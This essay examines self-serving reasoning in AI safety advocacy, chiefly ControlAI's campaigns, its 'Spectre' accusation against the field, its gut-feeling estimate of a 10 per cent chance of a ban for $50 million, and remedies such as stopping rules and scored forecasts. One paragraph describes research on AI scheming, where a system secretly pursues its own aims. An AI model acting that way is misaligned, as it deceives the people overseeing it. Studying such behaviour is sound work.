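Vitalik Buterin's *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025) offers a way to recognise such rationales. "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so clever that it ends in absurdity. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks how hard it would be to abuse a style of argument to defend a decision already made for other reasons. He writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing", and compares this to falsifiability in science.

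The simplest abuse is to redefine success after the results are in. If no law follows its briefings, the invented group can say it was really trying to raise awareness. If a poll then finds no change in awareness, it can say it was building relationships. Either claim might be true, but a group that can choose its aim this late can always claim success.

A self-serving rationale is harder to detect when it relies on a long chain of indirect benefits. Suppose a group holds a dinner for officials. A guest might come to trust the group, later join a ministry, and ask the group for advice. The minister might then follow that advice, and the resulting rule might prevent an accident. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance, the dinner has a 33 per cent chance of preventing an accident. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the figure is 3 per cent. The group has no evidence for either set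 of numbers, so it can choose the one that justifies the dinner. It is also unlikely to consider how the dinner could do harm, for example by convincing the guest that their country must win the race to superintelligence.

Some arguments for ControlAI's plan could be made even if the plan did harm. One reader put the chance of extinction at 1 to 5 per cent, multiplied it by annual world output of $111 trillion, and concluded that the world should spend at least $1.1 trillion a year on the problem and that ControlAI's proposed budget was therefore sound. Nothing in the calculation concerns ControlAI, so it would equally support an organisation that made matters worse. Another supporter argued that a ban was essential and that every plan for a ban they had seen required mass awareness, so there was no need to estimate whether raising awareness would do more good than harm. Evidence that awareness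 was backfiring would not change the conclusion of that argument.

The most common self-serving rationale around AI companies is "someone worse would do it." Altman used it in 2015 when he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. The claim is sometimes true, but an arms dealer can say it about every sale, and the speaker decides who counts as worse. Outsiders can test it only if the speaker names the rival, explains what the rival would do differently, and says in advance what would be a reason to stop.

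Buterin recommends holding principles that override clever reasoning, and avoiding incentives that distort it. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress on the most capable autonomous systems. This rule would also keep out careful employees who might do real good there. Its defenders can reply that someone who wants the job is badly placed to judge whether they are an exception to the rule.

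All these arguments last longer when only friends assess them. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, reports that AI safety researchers in the San Francisco area often share funders, offices and homes with the people who would have to criticise them. METR, which evaluates AI companies' models, has hired people from those companies and from the funders Coefficient Giving and Longview. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that people generally seem to handle such conflicts in good faith. But the students in the lawsuit experiment reasoned in self-serving ways without trying to deceive anyone, so good faith alone is not enough to prevent the problem.

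Transformer also describes a paper about research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The researchers who wrote it take the danger seriously, but they worry that the field is repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes 50 years ago. Most papers that report scheming come from a small, overlapping group who already expected very powerful AI soon, and who may read too much into odd behaviour. An adviser could likewise read too much into a lawmaker's polite remark that a briefing was fascinating.

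### The "Spectre"

In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's approach, accused much of the AI safety field of sharing a self-serving rationale. He called it the *Spectre* and described it as a dynamic rather than a person or group.

He began with four steps for getting a politician to act: gain their attention, inform them, persuade them, and find something they can do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest, because people already want to stay alive, yet policy organisations behave as if it were the hardest. He wrote that before ControlAI's present campaign, many policy experts had warned that politicians could not be told about extinction or superintelligence, and some had advised ControlAI to discuss "current issues" instead. Lawmakers have since signed, which he considers proof that the experts were wrong.

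Alfour listed the respectable ways to work on AI risk without telling the public or politicians about extinction. People can invest in Anthropic, join an AI company's safety department or an organisation that tests models, work at a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to officials, or fund any of these. He accepts that each choice is defensible on its own, but does not believe that so many people made these choices by coincidence. He blames fear of seeming extreme, a community that rewards overcomplicated plans, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies. Avoiding the subject feels like professionalism to those involved, he says. He thinks the public and politicians are hearing about the danger ten years too late as a result.

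The incentives he describes are real, as the ties among funders, researchers and companies show. But his theory is very hard to refute, because it can treat any objection as a symptom of the problem. He expected some readers to object that his evidence came only from Britain, or that a signature is not a regulation. He called these fair questions, but asked those readers to consider why they thought of them first. Any campaigner could dismiss any critic in the same way. The theory also benefits ControlAI, since a donor who accepts it has a reason to move money there from almost every other kind of AI safety work.

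The sceptic who had looked up five of the MPs on ControlAI's list replied that if the experts had told ControlAI to campaign about deepfakes, they were wrong. If they had told it to seek more support for Britain's AI Security Institute and for better tests of models, the sceptic said, nobody yet knew which strategy would work better, and the signatures of 35 MPs could not settle the question.

Alfour answered that his main point was honesty. He thinks many people would consider it dishonest for an AI policy organisation whose staff believe in extinction risk not to say so very clearly, whatever the consequences. He criticised the institute for publishing a report on trends in AI that does not mention extinction. The honesty argument does not depend on results, because a duty of candour would apply however many lawmakers signed. But he had also written that the alternatives to his approach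 "don't work", and that claim needs evidence about what the alternatives achieved.

People can also avoid the subject for reasons unrelated to money or friends in AI companies. One reader, who does not work on AI, found the arguments about extinction fairly convincing but feared that enforcing a ban would give governments control over hardware, software and perhaps private life. Another thought a good physicist should probably study how AI models work, and that without such research campaigners would find politicians harder to convince, because companies could say nobody had shown their systems to be dangerous. A third partly supported Alfour, suggesting that researchers may choose work they enjoy and then tell themselves it is the best way to reduce the risk, which would be a self-serving rationale even if nobody paid them for it.

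Caution may also have been right at first and wrong later. A politician who heard about extinction from AI in 2019 had no chatbot to try and no statement from company heads to read. An organisation that keeps quiet for strategic reasons should be able to show a dated internal plan listing which officials it will tell and what would show that it was time to tell them. Alfour's explanation would look much weaker if many organisations had such plans, and stronger if hardly any did.

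### The deepfakes campaign

Alfour included ControlAI in his accusation. He wrote that the group had started with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise". These were about the 2023 British AI safety summit, the EU's AI law and deepfakes, and the group had talked about extinction alongside many other things. Once it had raised money for a longer campaign about superintelligence, it began with traditional methods and found it hard to tell how much difference they made.

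ControlAI's deepfakes campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024. Supporters endorsed a statement that deepfakes "must be banned", in which ControlAI demanded legal liability for both the people who produce the technology and those who spread the content. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists several achievements, none of them a change in the law: the support of 64 British legislators, a motion in the Scottish Parliament that backed ControlAI by name, a coalition of organisations mostly from outside the AI risk field, and draft bills for Britain and the United States.

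In the argument about the Spectre, another critic called this campaign misleading, saying that it exaggerated the harm from deepfakes and relied on extremely selective statistics. The critic guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, mainly to slow AI development. Alfour denied that it was misleading. He pointed to the campaign site's claims that deepfakes make fraud and sexual abuse easier, and that anyone can make one from a single photograph or ten seconds of speech. He added that the page was written for the public, not for an internet forum, and that the full case was in a policy report. He asked the critic how serious ControlAI had made deepfakes seem, and which passages showed this.

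Nobody in the exchange showed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith. Its staff still say that the campaign was sincere, that deepfakes are a real problem and that they are proud of what they achieved, although they now work only on extinction risk. Someone can sincerely believe that a problem matters and still choose to work on it because donors will fund it. That person would find it very difficult to tell which reason had led to the choice.

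A manager who looked only at signatures would have seen no reason to abandon the deepfakes campaign, which Alfour now considers a distraction. It gained the signatures of 64 legislators in about seven months, or roughly nine a month, while the extinction campaign gained 125 in about 16 months, or roughly eight a month. Both totals include members of the devolved legislatures. The rates do not show which campaign had the better method, because a ban on deepfakes is probably an easier request and the number of staff may have differed.

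### A 10 per cent chance for $50 million

ControlAI's estimates of a 10 per cent chance of a ban for $50 million a year, and 30 per cent for $500 million, began as two people's guesses. A footnote said that the figures came "mostly by gut feeling", and listed six barriers that they had considered:

1. ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while it grows extremely fast.
2. Its more cautious estimates, such as how many people will see an advertisement for each dollar, have to hold.
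3. The approach has to work at $50 million a year, and donors have to keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. The subject has to become one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments have to act on a correct understanding of the danger, without confusion that makes their measures ineffective.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, have to join a ban, or the countries that do join have to be strong enough to deter the rest.

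For all six to have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, each needs an average chance of about 68 per cent, given that the earlier ones succeed. If the average is 50 per cent, the chance that all six succeed is 1.6 per cent. If the first three and the fifth each have a 90 per cent chance, the fourth and sixth still need about 39 per cent each to reach 10 per cent overall. That seems high for a treaty that would restrain both the United States and China, though a major accident could change their governments' minds quickly.

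One of the two colleagues gave up on such a calculation because people can push a probability as low as they like by adding more barriers. That worry is fair, and long lists of barriers also tend to leave out alternative routes, such as a treaty that a few governments negotiate before the public takes much interest. But relying on instinct does nothing to prevent a guess that is too high. Thinking about the barriers was still useful, since it had lowered the guess a little. The two guesses agree, but this is weak support because colleagues who wrote the same plan share most of their information and hopes.

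Readers objected at once. One thought the chance of success was enormously overestimated, asked whether ControlAI's staff had a record of accurate forecasts, and said they should start one now if they had none. Another pointed out that the plan gave no reason why the second figure should be 30 per cent instead of 3 or 0.3. A third objected to headlining an appeal for money with a forecast that readers had to take on trust, though not to the plans themselves or the reasons for thinking them cost-effective.

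Others defended ControlAI. One argued that success in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, may have little to do with running a non-profit, that a dishonest group could fake a record, and that demanding one would push campaigners to spend their time impressing forecasters. The reader who had asked for a record replied that markets were unnecessary and that a few annual reports would do, if their forecasts of cost and success usually proved right. That is a modest request, and a business seeking a large loan would expect to be asked for something similar.

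ControlAI's staff explained how they arrived at the figures. They argued that nobody has a good model of public opinion, so any formal estimate would also depend on instinct. They thought the title was acceptable, but changed it to avoid seeming like clickbait. The original title offered a 10 per cent chance of a ban for $50 million a year, and the new one refers to preventing extinction on that budget. One critic withdrew a negative vote, but another reader thought the new title was slightly worse, with some justification, because a donor can no longer see from it that failure is much more likely than success.

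The estimate also has no deadline, so nobody could ever declare it wrong. The plan's timeframe is "the next few years", and a reader asked whether the 10 per cent applied to one year of funding or several. Three years would cost $150 million and five $250 million.

### Whether hard numbers cure the problem

ControlAI guards against self-deception mainly by tracking clearly defined numbers, which it says prevent employees from misjudging how much progress they are making. It counts only declarations about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, and under that rule its own deepfakes campaign would have scored almost nothing.

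The rule is a good defence against drift, because an adviser who has spent a month on job losses cannot present that work as progress. But the rule does not show whether declarations bring a ban closer, so a rise in their number from 15 to 21 may not be progress. The definition is also loose. Read literally, it would include a speech that mentions extinction only to mock the idea, and a declaration that a lawmaker made because of the Hugging Face attack, provided that ControlAI had briefed them beforehand.

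Goodhart's law can apply to signature counts even if staff do not seek out sympathetic lawmakers. Staff who need more names can weaken the text until it commits nobody to anything. If signing brings a grateful post online and stops the emails from constituents, some lawmakers will sign just to be left alone. An observer then learns less from each new name than from the earlier ones, although the total keeps rising.

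When a reader asked how ControlAI deals with this, its staff pointed to the harder goals they had since added. Adding harder goals is better than defending an old target indefinitely, but an organisation can also change its target because progress on the old one has stalled. Outsiders could tell the difference if ControlAI announced each new goal with a date and a reason, and kept publishing the old count.

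A second measure that nobody tries to raise would also help. For example, an outsider could interview a random sample of the invented group's signatories each year, asking what they signed and whether they would vote for a ban. If there were 40 signatories in the first year and half of those interviewed would vote for a ban, that would suggest about 20 real supporters. If there were 60 in the second year and only a quarter would, that would suggest about 15, so the group would have met its target but lost support. The interviews would work only while advisers had nothing to gain from the answers, or they would start coaching lawmakers on what to say.

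### Guards that could have caught these cases

A target protects an organisation best if the organisation writes it down before the results arrive, along with a *stopping rule*, a result that would make it drop the project. For the deepfakes campaign, the rule might have been to stop after six months unless a certain number of its legislators had also spoken about extinction. The 64 signatures alone would not then have justified continuing. For the organisations that Alfour accuses, a rule might set a date by which they would tell every official they meet about extinction, unless doing so had caused some specific harm.

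MIRI announced a fundraising target and then reported missing it. After a disappointing comparison, the British programme Leaf dropped its residential courses, which is more impressive because participants loved them. But stopping rules can end good projects too early. A campaign with a 10 per cent chance of success over five years will usually look like a failure after two, so its stopping rule should depend on earlier signs of progress, such as whether supporters agree to harder requests.

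*Published denominators*, the totals from which successes are counted, make it harder to show only the good results. BlueDot reported how many people it had offered places on its 2022 course as well as how many later worked on AI safety. ControlAI publishes counts of both briefings and supporters, but readers have to compare them carefully. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), its founder, Andrea Miotti, writes that staff briefed over 200 parliamentarians and built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers. Dividing the second figure by the first (55 per cent) doesn't give a success rate, because the 200 include people outside Britain and some British supporters signed without a briefing.

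Organisations find it easiest to admit a failure once they have something better to offer. Alfour described the results of ControlAI's traditional methods as unclear while he was promoting the approach that replaced them. Admissions would be more useful if they concerned work the organisation is still raising money for. The charity evaluator GiveWell keeps a public list of its mistakes, and AI safety groups could do the same.

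People who are candid also attract criticism they could have avoided by staying silent. Jaime Sevilla, the head of the research organisation Epoch AI, said openly that on balance he supports faster AI development so that people can benefit sooner. One critic found this very hard to justify but felt bad about singling him out, because most organisations would probably not have been so frank. Donors could reduce this penalty by counting a published failure in an organisation's favour.

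*Scored forecasts* would have helped most with the 10 per cent estimate. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. ControlAI could turn some of the claims in its plan into such forecasts. For example, with $50 million a year, it expects to have two million supporters within one year and to be able to repeat its British results in most of the other G7 countries. It could also forecast next quarter's briefings and signatures on its present budget, which would give large donors a forecasting record to consider before they decide whether to fund it.

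A good forecasting record on signatures would not prove that the estimate for a ban was right, since a treaty is a much rarer event, but a bad record could lower that estimate sharply. Suppose ControlAI gave itself a 68 per cent chance of overcoming each of its six barriers, and its record showed that events happen only three-quarters as often as it predicts. The chance for each barrier would fall to 51 per cent, and the chance of a ban would fall from 10 per cent to less than 2. Coefficient Giving forecasts the results of its grants and records what happens, and Longview gives donors numerical predictions, neither of which needs a large staff.

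Evaluators without ties to an organisation can question what it chose to measure as well as how it counted the results. Some of the most favourable evidence about ControlAI comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which discloses its writers' links to the group. Readers who know of such links can be careful, but they don't know how far to adjust the result. Arb, which assessed AI Safety Camp, also had ties to it. An outsider would have had less reason to be kind, but might have taken weeks to learn what counts as good safety research.

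The field's habits make outside evaluators hard to find. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. One common answer, Transformer reports, was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Academic review is only a partial remedy, because it is slow and some overworked reviewers now hand the job to ChatGPT. A funder could instead pay someone from another field, such as a specialist in health campaigns, to evaluate a project chosen at random, as Oxfam's British branch does, and promise to publish the result whatever it is.

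Unpaid critics already do some of this work. The sceptic who searched for five MPs' statements learned something that no total could have shown, and ControlAI spent almost nothing on it. Alfour told him that he had misread the essay, had probably "got triggered" and should pause. Another reader answered that the critics were Alfour's allies, trying to help him see more clearly. ControlAI's staff responded better to criticism of their fundraising plan. They changed its title and removed the 30 per cent figure from its introduction, but both estimates remain further down.
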